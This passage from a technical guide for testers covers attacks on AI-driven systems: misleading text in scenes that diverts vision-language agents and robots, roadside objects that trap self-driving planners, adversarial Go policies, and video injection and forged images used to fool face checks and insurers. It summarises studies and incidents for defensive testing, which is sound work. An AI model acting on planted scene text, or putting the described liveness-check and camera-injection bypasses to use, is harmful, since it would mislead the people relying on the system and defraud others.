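The simplest defence is to remove writing from the image before the model processes it. This stops a robot from acting on an attacker's "Safe to land" sign, but it also removes real signs such as "Road Closed". Burbano and colleagues note that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using hand-held signs.

Chang and colleagues measured this trade-off on the image-editing agent. They gave it misleading text and legitimate notices, such as a copyright warning, in seven styles of wording. They counted the agent as following a text if its plan moved closer to the text's goal than to the user's request. The table gives the range of results across the seven styles, in per cent.

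| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29 | 17–65 |
| Extract text with conventional software | 1–5 | 24–36 |
| Extract text with a vision-language model | 2–14 | 65–78 |
| Remove every embedded instruction or warning | 0 | 0 |
| Read and judge text separately | 1–5 | 81–100 |

Complete filtering stopped every attack but also made the agent ignore every legitimate notice. A test that used only hostile text would have ranked it as the best defence. The same problem can occur without a filter. In a comparison of seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text and only 4% of the helpful text, so it resisted attacks mostly by ignoring text altogether.

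Testers need matched cases in which the same words are helpful in one scene and harmful in another. Chang and colleagues use the example "TURN RIGHT", which may guide a car around a roadblock, refer to a car park, or send the car off a cliff. The test should also include irrelevant writing, since a system can fail without an attacker. In one demonstration, a robot arm refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around".

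Accepting only text from trusted sources solves the problem in some closed settings. Burbano and colleagues mention a home speaker that obeys only members of the household. On a public street, a robot may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered, and the worker's cardboard sign carries no digital signature. If the robot accepted only official-looking signs, it would reject the cardboard sign and still accept a good counterfeit.

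On a phone or website, software can identify which parts of the screen other people can write in, and *MIRAGE* suggests using this information in defences. A camera pointed at a street provides no equivalent information.

### Separating reading from obeying

The most successful defence in the table splits the work among three calls to a model. The first call transcribes all the text and symbols in view without acting on them. The second receives the transcript and the user's request, and classifies the text as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the agent. The third makes the plan.

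With plain lettering, this arrangement kept the rate for misleading text at or below 3.3% on all seven models. Six of the models followed helpful text in at least 90% of cases, but DeepSeek-VL did so in only 38%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a tester should repeat the comparison with the model the product uses.

The separation is also incomplete. The second call still receives the attacker's words, now transcribed from the image into ordinary text. Chang and colleagues found that false claims that the task was already finished remained a threat for this reason. If the second call classifies a text as legitimate, the third ignores the user's request and plans from that text alone, so a single misclassification can let an attacker's sign determine the whole plan.

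Chang and colleagues argue that deceiving both the reading and the judging step is harder than deceiving one model, but they tested misleading text using fixed wordings. Given the results with pop-ups, a tester should let the attacker revise the text against all three steps. The steps also add delay. If each of the three calls took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 42 metres before the system produced a plan.

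Warnings in the model's instructions are easier to add but less effective. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which telling agents to ignore pop-ups or injected commands gave little or no protection. Showing the agent worked examples of careful reasoning made fixed attacks succeed less often.

### Checks outside the model

A separate obstacle detector could stop a vehicle regardless of the text on a sign. The robot trial suggests that the detector must be able to override the model, because GPT-4o identified the danger of a collision and still output a decision to proceed. The CHAI experiments did not include a radar or lidar check, so they don't show how many of the attacks one would have stopped.

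Whether such a check works also depends on the error. Radar could detect a vehicle in the robot's path, and a depth sensor could detect debris on a roof, but neither would show that a drone was following the wrong car or that a left turn onto an empty road led away from the destination. The system would need the planned route to catch the wrong turn, and a source other than the lettering to identify the police car.

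Chang and colleagues reproduced the "Safe to land" attack on another model, Qwen, and their three-step defence rejected the sign because people were visible on the roof. This was a single demonstration. The contradicting evidence came from the same image as the text, so an attacker who also hid the people from the camera might have succeeded.

Limiting the permitted actions helps only if the system doesn't need the action the attacker wants. DriveLM already chose from a set of high-level driving actions, but the attack worked because turning left is sometimes correct and so had to be in the set. A designer can more easily forbid actions that writing in a scene should never trigger, such as opening a delivery robot's parcel box. For an agent that uses a computer, the browser has a button's destination address even when the screenshot does not show it, so it could refuse downloads from unfamiliar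 addresses or ask the user first. Frequent questions would defeat the purpose of using an agent, though.

A designer could also allow text to make a robot more cautious but never less. Under this rule, a "Road Closed" sign could stop a vehicle, but a "Safe to land" sign could not get a robot to land on a crowded roof. However, anyone with a marker pen could then stop the robot, which is what the parcel thieves in the earlier threat model want.

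## Attacks that use context and behaviour to steer decisions

A robot can identify every object around it correctly and still make the wrong decision. Someone who understands its rules for waiting, giving way or choosing a route can arrange ordinary objects, vehicles or people so that the rules produce a bad result. In the deployed software that Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

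### Objects out of place

How a detector labels one object can depend on what else is in the image. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room. At some positions a leading detector of the time missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book, and relabel a real chair as a couch.

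The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in small steps and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below 0.5, which happened at 20.6% of positions. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the detector's original boxes, the rate was only 4.5%, so most of the disturbance came from partly covering objects the detector had originally found.

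Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest two ways one object can affect another without covering it. A detector classifies each region using features computed from a wider area, so neighbouring pixels influence the label. In one test, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when the researchers blanked out everything except the cat's pixels, and to "dog" when they added random noise outside the cat's bounding box.

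The other route is the step that removes duplicate boxes. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes its close neighbours. If a new object lowers the score of box A, box B, which A would otherwise have deleted, may survive and delete box C. Such changes can spread across the picture.

The detectors date from 2018, and pasting leaves unnaturally sharp edges that may have caused some of the errors. The experiment still suggests an easy test for a current system, in which the tester places a real but unexpected object in a scene, moves it around, and records how the system's detection of everything else changes.

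### Checks for contextual consistency

A defender can also use context to catch attacks. A contextual consistency check compares the objects in a scene with the combinations that occur in ordinary scenes. One simple score for a pair of objects *a* and *b* is

$$s(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a) is the share of ordinary scenes that contain *a*, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both. The score is zero if the objects appear together as often as they would if they occurred independently, positive if they do so more often than that, and negative if less often. Suppose stop signs appear in 5% of street scenes, motorway barriers in 10%, and both together in 0.02%. The ratio is 0.0002/0.005 = 0.04 and the score is about −3.2, so a stop sign beside a motorway barrier would probably raise an alarm. More elaborate checks also use size, position and the order of events.

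An attacker can satisfy such a check by putting the false object where it would belong, such as a projected pedestrian at a crossing or a counterfeit stop sign at a junction. If the check requires supporting objects, the attacker can add them, for example by putting cones and a warning board around a false "Road Closed" sign. An attacker who alters several labels at once can choose labels that are consistent with each other. Attacks that hide an object are even harder to catch, because a street without a pedestrian is normal.

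A defender can also check whether a model's predictions stay consistent over time. Evtimov and colleagues observed that predictions for physical adversarial objects varied a lot from one video frame to the next, and they suggest treating this as a possible sign of attack. Such a check might expose a printed pattern but not a real copy of a sign, which the model classifies consistently and correctly.

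A tester should stage each attack twice, once in an implausible place and once in the most plausible place the attacker could reach. The test should also include unusual scenes that involve no attack, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, because a check that dismisses unlikely objects could make a car hit a real one.

### How roadside boxes can stop a car for good

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) showed that two cardboard boxes beside a road, which fit almost any context, can stop a self-driving car permanently. The attack exploits a weakness in behavioural planning, the stage that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lane. Wan and colleagues call the result a *semantic denial of service*, because the software keeps running normally but an overcautious decision prevents the car from doing its job.

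The open-source driving system Apollo provides a clear case. Its planner kept a fixed sideways distance from every stationary object, then checked whether the remaining space was wide enough for the car. If G is the gap between an object on the left and one on the right, b the safety buffer and w the width of the car, the planner treats the lane as blocked when

$$G - 2b < w$$

Apollo's planner kept a buffer of 0.4 metres from each object and used a default car width of 2.11 metres. If a box stands just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, the two buffers leave 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres, which is narrower than the car, so the planner stops although the lane is empty. Autoware, another open-source system, used a buffer of 1.2 metres. On a lane of the same width, the boxes could stand more than 80 centimetres outside the lane and still stop the car.

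Testers need a way to distinguish this fault from sensible caution, since any car should stop for a box in its path. Wan and colleagues define a *planning invariant* with three parts: a driving scenario, a set of constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner must maintain while those constraints hold. They base the constraints on common driving norms. For lane following, the invariant is roughly

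$$\big(\text{every } x \in O \text{ is off the road, following or irrelevant}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not Stop}$$

O is the set of nearby objects. Stationary objects must be entirely off the road. Vehicles must be following the car or driving elsewhere with no sign of entering its lane, and pedestrians must be off the road with no sign of stepping onto it. A planner that stops under these conditions violates the invariant.

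The researchers' tool, PlanFuzz, searches for violations by evolution:

1. It takes a recorded driving situation and adds objects with random types, sizes and positions.
2. It moves any object that breaks a constraint to the nearest permitted position. A box that landed in the lane, for example, moves to the roadside.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the program came to the forbidden decision. In the Apollo case, this includes how far the remaining space was from being too narrow.
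4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters them, exchanges objects between them, and repeats.

The distance measure in the third step matters because the planner's output often stays at "keep driving" until it suddenly changes to "stop", so the output alone doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to that change. With both the distance measure and the enforced constraints, PlanFuzz found the known flaws in 46 seconds on average. It took 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the enforced constraints. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

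PlanFuzz found nine flaws across two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. The table groups them by situation.

| Situation | What the attacker adds | Cause of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Safety buffer too wide for the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Buffer around their paths too wide | Emergency stop |
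| Changing lane | A car following behind | Planner thinks the car occupies the target lane | Missed turn |
| Passing a stationary lorry by borrowing another lane | A vehicle parked ahead of the lorry, or a box off the road | Overcautious check for overlapping paths, or a probable programming bug | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | A person standing near the crossing or walking away from it | Planner expects the person to get in the way | Permanent stop or hard braking |
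| Junction with a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Planner waits for the bicycles to take their turn | Permanent stop |

PlanFuzz gave the planner the true position and type of every object, so perception errors did not cause these results. Wan and colleagues then ran one attack of each main kind in a simulator with the complete driving system. In the roadside-box attack, Autoware's car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Inspection of the code confirmed that the car would never have moved.

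The researchers also manually drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin on either side of a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. When they fed the recorded lidar data into Autoware, its planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, although the test was not closed-loop because a person was driving. The software versions are several years old, and the researchers did not test any commercial robotaxi.

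The flaws are harder to fix than to find. Wan and colleagues attribute only one of the nine to a likely programming mistake. The other eight come from cautious settings and rules that may prevent collisions elsewhere, so shrinking a buffer could make the car less safe. The researchers suggest varying the buffer with speed, because a car creeping past a box needs less room than one at 50 km/h. A planner could also look for suspicious arrangements of objects, although the attacker could then vary the arrangement.

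PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, finds only some of the dangerous arrangements, and cannot prove that no flaw remains. An outside tester without the code can still write the invariants and try permitted arrangements on a track, starting with the narrowest lane in the operational design domain.

### Hostile driving

A moving vehicle gives the attacker more control than a box, because its driver can react to what the victim does. The lane-change flaw arose because Apollo counted a nearby vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it was within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car 2.11 metres wide that drives in the middle of the adjoining lane comes within about 2.45 metres of the target lane's centre. An attacker could therefore stop the victim from changing lane by following it closely. In simulation, the target lane was empty, but the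 victim gave up the lane change and missed its best route. The attacker could keep following and do the same on each new route.

Pedestrians can exploit similar rules. Wan and colleagues describe a person who walks away from a junction in a way that makes the planner keep predicting a collision and braking hard. The braking could endanger the passengers and any vehicle behind, even though the person never enters the car's path.

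A real car stays visible from frame to frame and can come close enough to cause braking, which is hard to achieve with a spoofed car. Better sensors only detect the real car more reliably.

An attacker may also exploit the gap a planner requires before entering a junction. Suppose a robotaxi enters a roundabout only when the next vehicle is at least six seconds away. Four cars circling five seconds apart could keep it waiting indefinitely. A human driver might accept the five-second gap or edge forward until someone gave way. Robots that avoid one another by following a shared rule for giving way face a similar problem if one of them never yields.

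Wan and colleagues cite press reports from 2016 to 2019 in which Waymo, Volvo and Uber described or expected human drivers bullying their self-driving cars. One Waymo car had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its caution. A tester should also run each manoeuvre against a careful human driver. If the human also gets stuck, the manoeuvre blocks the road for everyone and the test reveals little about the planner. Useful measurements include the extra delay, the hardest braking and any missed turns. The report should also state whether the attacking driver broke a traffic law.

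### Opponents that exploit a learned policy

Programmers write Apollo's rules, but other agents learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent observes. Many learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. They become very good in the situations these games produce but may remain poor in situations a copy would never create. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to lead a particular victim into those situations. The attacker wins only by making legal moves and cannot alter the victim's observations.

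The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and score points for territory. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but could not read the weights.

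The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played older versions of KataGo that searched little, then faced stronger opponents as it improved.

The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker against this version.

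The new attacker exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo fails to detect the threat in time. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

The attacking program won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. But it loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. The strategy also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

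### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training games in December 2022. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without searching, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. An attacker retrained against the new version won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

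Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. In each row below, researchers had trained or adapted the attacker to beat the system it faced. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research.

| System | Defence against the ring attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
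|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 95.7 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56 |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
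| New program | Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78 |

Every defence failed against a new attacker, but the rates do not show a steady trend in KataGo's robustness, because the attackers differed and received different amounts of training. One of the attackers for the December 2023 version used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

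The nine-round defence came closest to an arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained an attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. That attacker won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, but the final attacker from the nine rounds kept winning even when KataGo searched many more.

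The last row of the table reports a test of whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead, and the ring attack beat it too. They consider self-play a likely cause, since an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

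The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not describe current releases. The results matter to testers mainly because Go should be an easy game to defend. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program plays far better than humans. KataGo's good record against the original attacker shows that replaying last year's attacks against a learned driving policy would prove little about the policy.

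Someone trying to trap a robotaxi on real roads gets few attempts unless they have a copy of the system or a close surrogate model, whereas the Go attackers played huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of the victim. Transfer between Go programs suggests that a surrogate can be enough. Testers should report the attacker's success rate, computing use and number of trial games.

Training a new attacker for every release takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive approach called MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which an agent fails and needs no trained attacker. MADRID suits an early search for weaknesses, but a situation it finds is a threat only if an opponent can steer the agent into it.

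In the more recent *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and a defender revised their programs over eight generations for a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, the defender partly recovered, and some failures persisted. At one stage, the attackers began targeting the newest defence itself. Each robot had only one run, so another might have gone differently.

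The driving trials counted a crash or leaving the road as a win for the attacker, a completed trip as a win for the defender, and running out of time as a tie. Under these rules, Wan and colleagues' attack with roadside boxes would count only as a tie. A tester concerned with denial of service should count a car that never arrives as a loss for the defender.

### Cones, phones and mass bookings

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of robotaxi services began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. The activists exploited a reasonable rule that a car should not drive off with an unexplained object on it. Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Police reports may deter people who film themselves, but they do not get a stranded car moving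 again.

Cones can disrupt a self-driving car even without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that stopped for more than ten minutes near cones that were not blocking its way. It called remote operators twice, which made matters worse, and then needed a roadside crew. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect that the planner was at fault, although Waymo published no explanation. A tester should include the remote operator in the trial and measure how long the whole recovery takes.

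In a project published in February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps display a traffic jam on nearly empty streets in Berlin by pulling a handcart containing 99 smartphones along them. Each phone accurately reported its slow movement, but the system wrongly treated 99 slow phones as many slow vehicles. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet identify handcarts.

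A consistency check could have compared the number of phones with the road space that many cars would occupy. At about seven metres per car, 99 cars in one lane form a queue nearly 700 metres long, while the phones in the cart were within a metre or so of each other. But such a check could mistake a full bus for an attack, and an attacker could evade it by spreading the phones among several people on foot. A robotaxi that takes its route from such a map could detour to avoid a false jam that its own sensors would not have found.

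In 2025, the programmer Riley Walz organised about 50 people to order Waymo cars to a dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. By his account, nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a small no-show fee. Each booking was valid on its own, and the prank worked because the service accepted far more of them than the street could hold. Waymo reportedly stopped accepting rides within two blocks until the next morning, which kept more cars out of the street but also left genuine customers nearby without service.

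## Forged and staged inputs submitted for a decision

Many systems, like the bank's face check, base decisions on a picture or video that an applicant, customer or courier supplies. An attacker can deceive these systems in three ways. A presentation attack targets a working camera. A *video-injection attack* uses software to replace the camera's output with another video. A *forged record* is a genuine-looking photograph, video or document of an event that never happened. A check that stops one of these may be useless against the others.

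| Attack | What is false | What a check has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | The subject | A live person is present, and it is the right person |
| Video injection | The source of the video | The images came from this camera just now |
| Forged record | The event | It happened, at the stated time and place |

### A fake subject in front of a real camera

Crude fakes still fool some face recognition products. Local government staff in Wenzhou, China, used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock them in, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). The OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) describes a test of 30 smart locks by three consumer associations, in which photographs opened three locks that used face recognition. The failure rate for face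 recognition was 10% only if all 30 locks had it.

Fortune (2019) reported that the AI company Kneron had fooled AliPay and WeChat payment tablets with masks, and a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol Airport with a photo on a phone screen. The evidence was Kneron's own account, and none of the operators responded to Fortune's questions.

A *liveness check* tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. A passive check looks for traces of a fake in the image, such as paper texture or a screen's pixel grid. An active check requires the person to blink or turn their head. A depth sensor easily rejects a flat photograph but may accept a well-shaped mask. Gilmer and colleagues cite successful attacks on a phone that used both depth and brightness.

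If the video comes from a real camera, passing a liveness check is evidence that a living person was there, but it does not show who that person was or whether they agreed to take part. A bank can compare the face with an identity document, but a system that only estimates age has no reference photograph. A teenager can ask an older sibling to sit in front of the camera, and the software may estimate the sibling's age correctly. Testers should therefore include real people who willingly take the user's place, as well as masks and screens.

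Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a high-quality prosthetic to patterned glasses, because the glasses fool only the software and the prosthetic also fools the guard. Tests that use only designed patterns would miss this attack.

A driver can fool a number-plate reader by fitting a copy of another car's plate. The software reads the number correctly but links the journey to the wrong owner. An operator can compare the car's model and colour with the vehicle register, although a driver can get past this check by copying the plate of a matching car. If cameras record the same number at two places 200 km apart within half an hour, a single car would have had to average at least 400 km/h, so at least one of the plates is probably a copy.

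### A false video in place of the camera

In a fraud that began in Shanghai in 2018, a group used injected videos to pass a government identity check. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives the prosecutors' account. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the check, a specially prepared phone sent the video instead of a live picture. The group's shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to clients. Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou.

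MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case. The version in Prompt Risk DB divides it into eight steps. In the first five, the attackers prepare by collecting identities, registering accounts, and obtaining phones and software. Only two steps involve the face-recognition model directly. The tax office therefore had other chances to stop the fraud, for example by examining new accounts or unusual invoices. A test of the model alone would not have covered those checks.

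The South China Morning Post gives 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the value of the fake invoices, but other sources treat roughly that sum as the group's earnings. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the pair "fraudulently" collected $77 million, and Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they allegedly netted the 500 million yuan. The group probably gained much less, because people who sell invoices don't earn their face value.

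袁 (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the suspects also helped others get past checks in payment, security and consumer apps. According to Biometric Update, online services offered to defeat face checks for 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38. A bank's threat model should therefore assume that an attacker without technical skill can buy help.

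A prompt to nod or blink is useful only if the attacker cannot prepare the response. An attacker can pass a fixed routine with one video. If the system asks for three of four possible actions in random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sequences, and one prepared video matches about 4% of them. But an attacker who can switch between four short clips, one for each action, can answer any sequence.

Live face-swapping further weakens prompts to perform an action, because the attacker performs the action while software changes the face. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a red team at the biometric company iProov combined face-swap tools with virtual camera software and passed liveness checks in a test environment. SecurityBrief US adds that such tools can reproduce the facial motion and image artefacts that the checks expect. The exercise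 shows the attack is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds against banks, and iProov has a commercial interest in the threat.

The defender also needs evidence about where the video came from. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines a common design in which a phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. The server therefore depends on a device that the attacker may own. The app can search for a virtual camera, use the phone's secure hardware to check that nobody has modified the software, or compare movement in the video with the phone's motion sensors. It can also flash random colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the face.

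An attacker who controls the phone's operating system may be able to hide the virtual camera or falsify the motion readings. Secure hardware is harder to fool, but requiring it excludes honest customers with older phones. Even a perfect check of the phone would not stop an attacker from holding a mask in front of it. Testers can assess the phone check and the liveness check separately by playing the same fake video on a screen in front of an unmodified phone and then feeding it through a virtual camera. If only the injected version succeeds, the liveness check is probably detecting the screen rather than the fake face.

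### A record of an event that never happened

In August 2026, a landscaper working at Pandan Reservoir in Singapore told a colleague that he had seen a crocodile in the water. He had used a generative AI tool to insert the animal into his own photograph. The Straits Times' *5 weeks' jail for man who used AI to create fake image* reports that the authorities suspended all water activities and hired a specialist to track the crocodile. The landscaper used the tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He confessed after a water agency employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone. In December, a court sentenced him to five weeks in jail.

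People made the decision in this case, but an automated report system could make the same mistakes. The second piece of evidence came from the same person and the same tool as the first, so it added almost nothing. The man told the court he did it for amusement, and a threat model limited to people seeking money would have left him out.

IBTimes UK's *Landscaper Used Gemini AI Twice to Fool Boss With Fake Crocodile Photo* (2026) identifies the tool as Google's Gemini. Google gives images made with Gemini an invisible watermark that software can look for. Finding the watermark is good evidence that AI generated or edited an image, but its absence proves little because other tools may not add one.

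Forged records can also reach a system through injection. A DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, complained that a driver had immediately marked his order as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of food at his door. DoorDash confirmed that it had removed the driver's account, according to ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026). The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* notes that drivers can typically submit only photos taken inside the app. The customer speculated that the driver had used a modified phone and a hacked account, and copied the door from a photo of an earlier delivery. If he was right, the driver bypassed the app's camera in the same way that the Shanghai group bypassed the phone's camera.

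Insurers are an obvious target for fake images. In June 2026, the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Guilford County woman faces insurance fraud, related charges for using AI* announced charges against a woman accused of supporting claims for $4,876 with AI-altered pictures and images of damaged goods from the internet. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas Park woman arrested for using AI to make fake insurance claim* reports that Florida police arrested a motorcycle owner accused of using fake photographs to claim for a crash in April. According to the report, police records showed that the crash had happened in February, when the motorcycle was uninsured. Both cases are allegations, not convictions.

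A buyer in China used an AI-generated video of dead crabs to get a 195-yuan refund, according to China Daily (2025). The seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the money.

Inconsistencies and outside records exposed several of these forgeries. Like ID.me's count of attempts, however, published cases leave out the forgeries that nobody detected.

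Industry figures have the same limitation. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* cites the insurer Zurich's estimate that AI plays a part in 20% of fake claims. 최 (2026), in *사고 안 났는데 파손 사진 뚝딱”…AI 이용한 보험사기 급증*, cites a BBC report that Admiral, a British insurer, detected 71% more AI-related fraud in 2025 than in 2024, though the figure may cover other fraud too. Better detection could explain part of the increase. The methods included inventing gold watches, exaggerating scratches, and adding the claimant's number plate to a photograph of someone else's damaged car.

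Small insurance claims attract fraud when insurers pay them quickly. Habertürk's *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı* reports that Turkish insurers often pay for minor damage quickly on the basis of photographs. The founder of FraudFlow, which sells detection software, says that AI tools can produce convincing images of damage in 10 to 15 seconds. His company had identified 39 suspicious claims worth about 6.5 million lira, an average of roughly 167,000 lira each.

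### What provenance can establish

A *provenance check* examines where a file came from and what has happened to it since. In one method, the camera computes a short digest of the picture and signs it with a secret key. The recipient verifies the signature with the corresponding public key. Changing even one pixel changes the digest, so the signature no longer matches.

A valid signature shows that a device with the secret key signed this exact file. The device can include a time and place in the signed data, but the recipient has to trust its clock and location sensor. The signature doesn't show that the scene was real. Someone can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, and the resulting file will have a valid signature. A claimant can also take a new photograph of a dent from last year.

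A missing signature is weak evidence of fraud, because many cameras do not sign pictures and some messaging services remove signatures. Testers should submit signed pictures of screens and old damage, along with unsigned pictures from honest users.

Software that looks for traces of AI in the pixels can flag more genuine pictures than forged ones when forgeries are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain a forged picture, and a detector flags 90% of forgeries and 5% of genuine pictures. It flags 90 forged claims and 495 genuine ones, so only about 15% of flagged claims contain a forgery. The insurer could reasonably ask those 585 claimants for more evidence, but refusing them all would mostly punish honest customers.

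The extra evidence should be hard for the claimant to prepare in advance. A Chinese legal commentator quoted by China Daily advises sellers to ask for a video showing several specific actions. This works like a random prompt in a face check, and it becomes weaker the more time the customer has to generate a response. Asking for the crabs back would have been a stronger check. China Daily reports that Chinese platforms have begun to scale back policies allowing refunds without returns.

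Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that measures outside the model are often a better investment than a more robust model. The argument fits forged records well because even a perfect image classifier could not tell that a real photograph of a damaged motorcycle was two months old.

### Tampered medical scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative model to add or remove signs of lung cancer in three-dimensional CT scans. Three radiologists unaware of the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of scans with added tumours and judged patients healthy in 94% of scans with the cancer removed. After learning about the attack, they still misjudged 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removals. This second trial used only 20 scans, so its percentages are imprecise, but they give little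 reason to rely on warning staff as a defence.

In this attack, someone alters a genuine scan before the doctor or diagnostic software receives it. The attacker needs access to the hospital's network or stored files, unlike someone filing a false insurance claim. Provenance is much more useful here because a signature made inside the scanner would expose any later change, though it would not expose a genuine scan of the wrong patient.

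In *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), Mirsky and others later proposed a detector that learns from genuine scans, so it needs no examples of tampering. It could help with older scans that lack signatures. Testers should still let the attacker adapt to it.

### How biometric tests deal with open-ended attacks

Nobody can list every mask an attacker might make, so ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, groups fakes into *species*. A species contains fakes made by the same method but based on different people. Printed photographs of 20 faces might form one species and silicone masks of the same faces another.

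Part 3 of the standard defines separate error rates for attacks and for genuine users:

$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{m_s}{N_s}, \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{r}{N_g}$$

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for species *s* is m_s/N_s, where m_s is the number of fakes of that species that the system classifies as genuine and N_s is the number that testers present. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is r/N_g, where r is the number of genuine presentations that the system classifies as attacks and N_g is the total number of genuine presentations.

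Suppose testers present 100 fakes of each of three types, and the system accepts 2% of printed photographs, 5% of replayed videos and 30% of silicone masks. The average acceptance rate is 12.3%, but an attacker who can obtain a silicone mask has a 30% chance of success at each attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

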